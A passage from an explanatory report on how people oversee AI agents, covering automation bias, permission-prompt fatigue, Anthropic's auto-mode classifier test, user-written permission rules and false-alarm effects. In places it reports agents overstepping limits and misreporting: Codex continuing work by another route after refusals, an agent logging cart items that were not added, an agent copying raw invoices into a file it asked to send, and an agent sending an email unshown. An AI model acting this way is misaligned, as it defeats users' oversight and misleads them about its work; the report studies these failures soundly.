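For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of these designs. The new display listed the task's requirements and marked each one with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the relevant place in the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

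Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48 for each display. The new display did not help them catch more wrong answers. According to the paper's averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and missed 11 with each display. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original display.

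It did make people more confident in their judgements when they missed an error, raising their average from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. That was slightly higher than their average when they caught an error, which was 4.2. A company therefore couldn't find the bad reviews by asking its reviewers how sure they were.

In He and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants who could edit plans were less confident in the planning than those who could not, perhaps because they saw how much could go wrong while editing. Yet they were no better at telling good plans from bad. Confidence can apparently rise or fall without changing how many errors people catch.

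The green ticks may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Participants who used the ticks to save time were relying on the agent's report, although it looked like an independent inspection.

With only twelve participants, these figures are very uncertain. If every judgement counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 13 points worse to 21 points better with the new display, so the display could be harmful or very useful. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original, but the interval for this difference includes zero. The interval for the increase in people's confidence when they missed an error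 only just excludes zero, and this is one of many comparisons. The increases in speed and false confidence both need to be replicated with more people.

Small studies like these are better at showing how people make mistakes than how often they make them. When several users explain that they accepted a wrong answer because the steps were logical, we learn that this happens and how they reasoned. These users were more familiar with agents than most people are, so inexperience is unlikely to be the reason.

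### Doctors who received wrong advice

Expertise in the subject might offer more protection than familiarity with agents. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice and their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

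Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. The second group received wrong advice on only three of the six cases, so the harm was probably concentrated in those three. If so, the wrong advice lowered scores on them by about 28 percentage points.

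The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. The doctors who got wrong advice lost the help that the others received, and they may also have been misled. Only being misled is a commission error. A doctor who would have failed a difficult case on her own loses nothing by following wrong advice, but she still scores lower than a colleague who was given the right answer.

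The trial may also understate the problem. The advice was wrong in half of the cases, which should have made an attentive doctor suspicious. A doctor would have much less reason to doubt the advice in a clinic where it is wrong once in fifty cases.

### Telling the causes apart

A missed error looks the same in a company's records whatever caused it. The reviewer may have trusted the system too much, made too little effort, lacked the knowledge to recognise the error, or looked at a display that didn't show it.

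Overtrust is a good explanation for much of what happened in He and colleagues' study. Participants who could not edit the agent's plans trusted 87% of them, though the agent completed only about 54% of their tasks correctly. Overtrust explains less of what happened in Skitka's first experiment. Students there thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. They gave these estimates after the flights, so they may have trusted the aid more while they were using it. But students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that many had left the monitoring to the aid.

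Low effort is easiest to see when people admit to it. One participant in He and colleagues' study said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This was not unreasonable, since a good plan earned a bonus of only five pence. One of the Microsoft participants saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Lack of effort can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. In the third Microsoft experiment, participants who missed an error spent about four minutes on the answer, almost as long as those who caught one. Many of them checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, but the mistake was elsewhere. More time would have helped only if they had spent it on the part that contained the mistake.

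Reviewers are more likely to know where to look for errors if they know the subject. The aquarium charges Washington residents less, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the twelve participants noticed the assumption. Someone who has never heard of the discount has no reason to ask about it, however carefully she reads. But reviewers who know the subject can still miss errors, as the doctors in Pakistan showed.

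Sometimes the display itself is wrong or incomplete. In the first Microsoft experiment, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have found the error only by opening the cart. Similarly, the officers of the Royal Majesty plotted their course every hour but could not discover their error that way, because they relied on a GPS receiver that had lost its signal.

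A manager who doesn't know why an error survived review can easily make reviews worse. Suppose a developer approves a faulty migration because the agent's summary left out the skipped test, and the manager responds by requiring everyone to spend twice as long on each summary. This doubles the effort of each check without raising the detection rate for that kind of error, so by the threshold rule, her staff now have less reason to review than before.

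## What happens when an agent asks for permission again and again

Someone who reviews an agent's finished work usually reads one report per task, but a developer who approves each action may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. She has to notice the rare dangerous one while thinking about other work, much like the participants who had to watch gauges that seldom required them to act.

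### From the request to the click

When Claude Code runs in Manual mode, it checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules. Some actions, such as reading a file, never need approval. Users can add their own rules to allow or block others. If no rule applies, the program pauses the agent and shows a prompt. The user can approve the action once, approve it and choose "don't ask again", or refuse it.

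Refusing an action does not always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One developer who spoke to Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eventually Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits set by those refusals.

Approval prompts often give the user little information about the action they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

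That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to their files. These reports describe only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often skipping the prompts leads to harm.

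Even a user who reads permission prompts carefully will sometimes approve a harmful action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name are what she would expect, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file. The prompt doesn't mention this, so reading it more carefully would not help her.

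### Browser and phone warnings

Long before AI agents, researchers found that people habituate to the security warnings on browsers and phones, meaning that they respond less and less as they see them repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. The closer the match, the less attention the person pays. An agent's dangerous request is therefore easy to miss if it appears in the same dialog box as a hundred harmless ones.

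Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The next year, the same group found that showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. In another experiment, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those people later said it was because they saw warnings every day.

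Vance and colleagues criticised such experiments for showing people far more warnings in a short session than they would normally see. This criticism applies less to coding agents, whose users may now see that many prompts in an ordinary working day.

Their own experiments lasted longer. In one, participants viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive workdays while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Their attention fell over the week and recovered only partly overnight. In the other, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw a warning about the permissions each app wanted. They heeded the warnings much less over time. Other participants saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, for example with a red background or a jiggling motion, and continued to heed them more often than the first group.

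People who install one app after another without trouble have some reason to take later warnings less seriously, so the decline alone does not prove habituation. The comparison between the two groups is better evidence, because a jiggling warning does not make an app more dangerous. If participants had only been reasoning about the risk, the decline would have been the same in both groups. Some may have taken the red background as a sign of greater danger, but habituation probably explains most of the difference.

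Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. A developer who has dismissed other dialog boxes for years may therefore click through an agent's first prompt. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) notes that attention recovers after a time without warnings, but someone who works with an agent every day rarely gets such a break.

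### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which gave the 97% approval rate for permission prompts and the 39% rejection rate for plans, also shows how many Claude Code users avoid the prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. (A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one that deletes a folder.) Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files too. 62% of users had run the agent with prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

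Anthropic argued that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through reflexively. But careful users could approve just as many, because the rate depends on three things:

approval rate = (1 − q) × a + q × (1 − d),

where q is the share of requests that are dangerous, a is the share of harmless requests the user approves, and d is her detection rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. A user who catches every dangerous request will approve 96.9% of all requests, and a user who catches none will approve 97.0%. In practice, nobody could tell these two users apart by their approval rates.

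Hossain and colleagues gave 20 volunteers a conventional prompt and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The volunteers approved 110 of the 120 harmless requests and 66 of the 120 unsafe ones, or 73% overall. If only one request in 1,000 had been unsafe and they had approved each kind at the same rate, they would have approved about 92% overall. They would have looked more careless, despite being just as good at catching unsafe requests.

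Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, put the rate at 93%. Users may have become less attentive since then, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that deserved refusal. The users who refused most often may also have stopped using manual approval.

The 62% figure counts anyone who has ever chosen "don't ask again" for a harmless command, along with people who always work without prompts. The 25% of sessions that start with prompts off are a clearer concern, because even attentive users can't refuse an action the agent never asks about. The earlier usage study showed that auto-approval becomes more common as users gain experience.

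### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To test attention to permission prompts directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

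Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, the AI model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
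| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added little as a backup to the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at about that rate, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse the dangerous command than a harmless one.

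Habituation would produce this decline, but it may not be the only cause. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and then the late group would include more people who were careless from the start.

Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other software. Or they may not have cared much, since the projects weren't theirs. By the threshold rule, someone who loses nothing when a command does damage has little reason to check it, and a developer working on her own code might read more carefully. But the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated,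 so in some ways the task was easier than it would be at work.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better with a conventional prompt, refusing 45% of unsafe requests. They had only 12 decisions to make, reviewing was their whole job, and half of the requests were unsafe. The requests were also different, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of these causes. Still, the gap suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on how well people can review.

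Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it ran the comparison itself and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about Anthropic's figures, readily accepted that people review badly when they have to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The 89% also means little without the rate of false blocks, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's report on the experiment doesn't give this rate for the testers or the classifier. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so it may do somewhat worse on real mistakes than on the planted commands.

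*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of auto mode, found more false blocks. It used 102 harmless tasks, each paired with a dangerous one that had the same request and command. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks. But the test used another company's model as the classifier and pairs designed to be hard to tell apart, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

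Even a low false-block rate adds up over a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, even if the agent does nothing dangerous. We therefore can't tell from the Gusto figure how many of the blocks were useful.

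Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but less strongly than a random trial would, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged sessions in that mode even if it were just as common overall.

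### When users write their own rules

Users could answer fewer prompts if they made some decisions in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents often make users choose between tiresome manual approval and automated decisions that are hard to inspect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested an alternative in which users set their own standing rules.

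The study analysed data from 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, were not part of what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had already allowed eight of the requested actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

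| | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mostly because they approved these actions when the assistant asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions it asked about. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

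Their 67% approval rate is not directly comparable with the other groups' rates, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, and the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. This can't explain why the group blocked a smaller share of actions overall, since that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. After adjustment, the share of actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with its own rules than in the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the other group was about 15 points and less certain.

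Only 94 of the 113 participants were in the original randomised sample. Yan recruited the other 19 later and put them all in the group that wrote rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94, the gap between the people who wrote rules and those who decided on every action was even larger, at 25 points, but only 16 people had written rules. If the three designs were equally likely, we would expect about 31. The study analysed only people who finished, and more may have given up when they had to write rules, so the groups may have differed in more than the design they used.

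The number of prompts doesn't explain the result. The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided on every action, yet approved more of the unrequested actions. The study took about 11 minutes, probably too little time for much fatigue to build up. Those who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, so quick judgement may explain many of the approvals.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible, because people can welcome an action they didn't ask for. The participants who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but let it announce their trip publicly only 21% of the time. The 40% approval rate for unrequested actions is therefore not the share of errors that participants missed.

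Participants' earlier answers are a better test of whether they approved actions they didn't want. Before the simulation, they had said which kinds of action the assistant should never take. Among those who wrote rules, the assistant later asked 56 times to do something the same person had said it should never do, and they approved 24 of those requests. People may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or approved without remembering what they had said, and Yan's data can't show which. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor sign of how often users approve actions they don't want.

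### Trust, haste and fatigue

Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, found that people approve an agent's requests without reading them for several reasons, including trust in the agent. Of those who answered the questions on permissions and oversight, 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. But some interviewees relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do, and may have trusted the sandbox more than the agent.

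Others didn't have time to review every request. One interviewee often approved them without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another said there was "no way" to go through all of them. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." This could be trust, if the interviewee had learned that such requests were safe, or habituation, if the interviewee had stopped noticing what was in them.

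In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. The survey can't show how much fatigue or overload contributes, because the question combined all three reasons and was about the agent's reasoning, not its permission prompts.

An employer could learn more by watching when people's attention changes. A developer who approves requests because she trusts the agent will probably read more carefully after it makes a serious mistake. If a deadline is the cause, she will probably improve once it has passed, whatever the agent has done. Habituation should weaken after a holiday or when the prompts look different, and if she has too much to read, fewer prompts should help. Persuading her to trust the agent less would help only if trust is the cause.

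People may not know how inattentive they have become. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, and 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. These practitioners may be more careful than Anthropic's testers, since they were describing their own work. But a user must notice that a request is dangerous before she can slow down for it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people handle routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to more deliberate thinking in the middle of a task.

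This also matters for tools that use people's past approvals to decide what to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and should not by itself count as a lasting preference. For example, a developer who approves forty deletions on the afternoon of a deadline has not decided to allow every future deletion.

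## What too little trust does

A user may dismiss a warning about her agent because she has stopped trusting the warning, though this can look like too much trust in the agent. Suppose a developer adds a program to her coding agent that reads each command and sounds an alarm if the command looks dangerous. She reads the first few alarms carefully, and all of them are about harmless commands. By the twentieth, she closes the alarm without looking. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them altogether. It differs from habituation, in which users hardly notice the warning, because the developer still notices the alarm but doesn't believe it.

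### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of responding to an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. In an example from Yamani (2025), *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, people comply with a smoke detector if they leave the building when it goes off, and rely on it if they stay inside when it doesn't. Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than Lee and See's, which covers any use of automation.

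People who hear many false alarms have reason to doubt the next alarm, but not to doubt the system when it is silent. In theory, then, false alarms should reduce compliance (acting on alarms), and misses should reduce reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people who monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. According to Yamani, who worked on the study, one version of the aid was always right. The others were right 70% of the time, and one of these leaned towards false alarms and another towards misses.

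The results matched the theory. People complied more with the aid that was prone to misses and relied more on the one that was prone to false alarms. But their trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error, so a trust questionnaire could not have shown whether someone had begun to ignore alarms or had stopped relying on the aid when it gave none. Trust grew during the experiment only among people whose aid was perfect. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since the other aids were wrong 30% of the time, a rate that Yamani calls unrealistically high.

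False alarms may also make people rely less on a system's all-clear signals. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the 3 was present or a green cue indicated that it was absent. For two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. The group with the less accurate red cues gave the green cues no measurable weight, although these were as accurate as the other group's. In two further groups, less accurate green cues did not change how students responded to red ones.

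Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that this pattern may arise because people are more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm, and therefore stop relying on silence as soon as they doubt the system at all. A developer who reacted this way to a safeguard's false alarms would ignore some of its alarms and also feel she had to check the commands it passed. Another explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but at least in its simplest form it does not fit well, because the students could see both cues and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

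### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds if danger is rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of dangerous commands and sounds falsely for 5% of safe ones, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 commands, it would catch 99 dangerous ones and sound falsely for 4,995 safe ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent | Total |
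|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe commands | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of commands that are dangerous (the base rate), h is the share of dangerous commands that set off the alarm, and f is the share of safe commands that do. For half of the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.1%. The silence is much more informative, since only one silent case in about 95,000 is dangerous.

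Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often ignore the base rate, or how often the danger occurs, when they decide how sensitive an alarm should be. Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock calculated the effect on car collision warnings in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). In their example, a warning catches 99.23% of impending collisions and sounds falsely in only 0.5% of safe cases. One alarm in six is correct if one case in 1,000 is dangerous, but only one in 50 is correct if the danger occurs in one case in 10,000.

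A designer can make alarms more credible by requiring stronger evidence before they sound, but the system will then miss more dangers. By Parasuraman and Hancock's formulas, making 80% of the alarms real at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower the share of collisions caught from 99% to about 93%. The stricter system could still be safer. If drivers heeded 90% of its alarms but only half of the original system's, they would respond to about 84% of impending collisions instead of about 50%. These response rates are invented, but they show why a designer needs to know how people react to alarms as well as how many dangers the system detects.

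Ignoring alarms can also be undertrust, even when the user is right that nearly all of them are false. The alarm in the table raises the chance that a command is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 51. If a mistake would take five hours to repair and the developer recognises half of all dangerous commands, the threshold rule justifies spending up to about three minutes on each alarm rather than closing it unread.

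### Losing trust in the safeguard

Some alarms in use are as unreliable as the one in the table. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified as false 313 of the 315 alerts of possible conflicts between aircraft that a West African air traffic system produced over 11 months. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that, in US centres handling planes en route, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

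Yet frequent false alerts don't always lead controllers to ignore alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar data for 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to miss them. They had often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves and didn't need the alert to spot a conflict. An alert that is right half the time is also much easier to take seriously than one that is right 2% of the time.

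In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for other aircraft while doing a tracking task that resembled flying. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less and did better at the tracking task, perhaps because they no longer interrupted it for every alert. By contrast, students in Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. The cry-wolf effect is therefore not certain, but the risk is probably greater for people who are busy with something else and can't see the danger well themselves, as is true of many users of coding agents.

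A user of an agent with a safeguard must decide how far to trust each, and false alarms can lower trust in the safeguard while raising trust in the agent. Whenever a developer investigates an alarm and finds a harmless command, she sees that the safeguard made a mistake and the agent behaved well. She may eventually switch the safeguard off because she no longer trusts it, while her trust in the agent has stayed the same or grown. A manager who found the agent running unsupervised might warn her about the agent's errors, but this would not restore her trust in the safeguard.

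In Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A user who abandons such a classifier because of a few false blocks, and goes back to approving every command herself, may be replacing a good check with a poor one.

### Using reliable automation too little

The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study would have done better if they had always followed the cues. They would have been right about 81% of the time in the groups with the less accurate cues and about 92% in the groups with the more accurate cues. Their scores in the final round correspond to about 77% and 88%, assuming they did not favour either answer. With the less accurate cues, practised students did no better than they had without any cues.

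Haley Short's 2026 thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, describes a pattern in how people perform with automated aids. They generally do better with an aid than without one, but when the aid is highly reliable, they do worse than it would have done alone. With less reliable aids, they do about as well as the aid. Researchers call this pattern "ironic efficiency".

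Arithmetic may explain part of it. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions, and its user overrules it one time in five, without being able to tell when it is wrong. If the aid is right 90% of the time, she will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, she will be right 62% of the time. Overruling the better aid lowers her accuracy by 16 points, compared with eight for the weaker one, because more of the answers she changes were correct. A reviewer does the same kind of damage when she edits an agent's plan that had nothing wrong with it. To avoid this, people would have to overrule automation less often as it improves.

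In two experiments by Short, 208 and 163 people used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. The forecast was either 70% or 90% reliable. People depended more on the more reliable forecast, but still tended to use it less than they should have. They also reported high trust at both levels, so underuse does not always come from distrust. Some people may trust a forecast and still prefer their own judgement.

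Distrust can also spread from a bad system to a good one. In another thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones, one of which was perfectly reliable. They trusted and used the reliable drone less when the other was unreliable. This seems to conflict with the milk plant study, where distrust of a pump did not spread to an independent component. Participants may have seen the two drones as parts of one system, or as examples of the same technology. A developer who has had trouble with one agent may place too little trust in a better one from another company.

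### How much one error matters

A single visible error can reduce trust by more than it should. Suppose an agent has completed 100 tasks without a mistake and then fails at one. A user who began with no opinion about its failure rate should raise her estimate from about 1% to about 2%. If she stops using the agent altogether, she is giving one failure more weight than a hundred successes. Stopping could still be reasonable if the failure did serious harm or revealed a problem that would affect many other tasks.

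The best-known evidence is Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey's 2015 work on "algorithm aversion". People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Short also cites a study in which patients imagined receiving one false positive result from a breast cancer screening and expected to trust the test less afterwards and delay their next screening.

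It is less clear whether one error has such a strong effect with current AI agents, because few studies have tested this directly. The closest evidence is *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five everyday tasks, such as finding a payment deadline and planning a schedule, and rated their trust in it after each one.

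Trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, after the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. Students also wanted the agent to ask before acting more on this task than on any other, with an average rating of 4.65 out of 5. They often tolerated imperfect output, but objected when the agent took an irreversible action without showing them first, even if they thought the result was good. Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not draw the same objection, perhaps because students could verify the answer themselves.

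The email was listed second of the five tasks. If the students did the tasks in that order, their trust recovered on the later ones, which would suggest that they were judging each task separately rather than giving up on the agent. But the study was small, each session lasted about 45 minutes, and it did not test what happens after a single error. Wanting to see an email before an agent sends it is also not undertrust, since a sent message can't be recalled.

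Developers as a group have not abandoned AI because of visible errors. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey complained about AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". Yet Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share using agents at work rose from 31% in that survey to 59% in April 2026. Developers could still have lost trust sharply but temporarily after an error, and these figures give little information about people who tried an agent once and gave up.

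### What undertrust looks like with AI agents

The simplest form of undertrust is refusing to delegate. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 52% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey either did without agents or preferred simpler AI tools. In April 2026, 37% of respondents neither used agents nor planned to. Only some of this is undertrust, because an agent may be a poor choice for someone's work, and 28% of respondents said that company policies stopped them from using agents. Refusing to delegate also keeps the people most inclined to doubt an agent's work from reviewing it.

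A user may also delegate a task and then redo it. If an agent writes a sound database migration and the developer discards it and writes her own, she repeats work that was already done. In survey data, this is hard to distinguish from necessary repairs. In the 2025 survey, 45.2% of respondents said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time, but many of them may have been fixing real mistakes.

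Checking everything can leave the dangerous actions poorly checked, even though it looks like the most responsible form of undertrust. Suppose a developer has 25 minutes a day for checking, and her agent takes 400 actions, 20 of which could do serious damage. If she trusts the other 380, she can spend 75 seconds on each risky action. If she trusts none of the 400, she has less than four seconds for each, and approval fatigue will probably make her less attentive as the day goes on. The risky actions then get little scrutiny, much as they would if she trusted them too much.

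### Surveys of distrust and checking

Surveys suggest that many developers distrust AI output without checking all of it. Of the 1,100 respondents to Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 82% were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents. When asked how often they let agents complete tasks without intervention, 36% said never, because they review everything before an agent changes or opens any files. Another 24% said rarely, 19% sometimes, 15% often and 6% mostly.

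Concern about accuracy is not quite the same as distrust, and Stack Overflow does not report how many of the concerned respondents also reviewed everything. The respondents may not be typical either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual surveys, which the company promotes mainly through its own channels. The same is probably true of the April survey.

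A survey by Sonar found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% say they always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in showing that people check too little.

If both figures describe the same developers, at least 48% of them neither fully trust AI code nor always check it. "Not fully" covers everyone from developers who expect an error in one of every 1,000 changes to those who expect an error in every second change. The first group may have good reason to skip some checks, particularly on a prototype. The second group is probably short of time or relying on a later test to catch the errors. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask how often developers expect the code to be wrong and which changes they leave unchecked.

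## How the AI system's own behaviour changes users' trust

Pilots learn how far to trust an autopilot mostly by seeing how it performs, but readers use the prose around a language model's answer to judge whether it is right. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews research in which coherent text and a confident tone led people to overestimate a model's reliability. References also raised trust, even when the model had made them up, though trust typically fell once people checked them and found them inaccurate.

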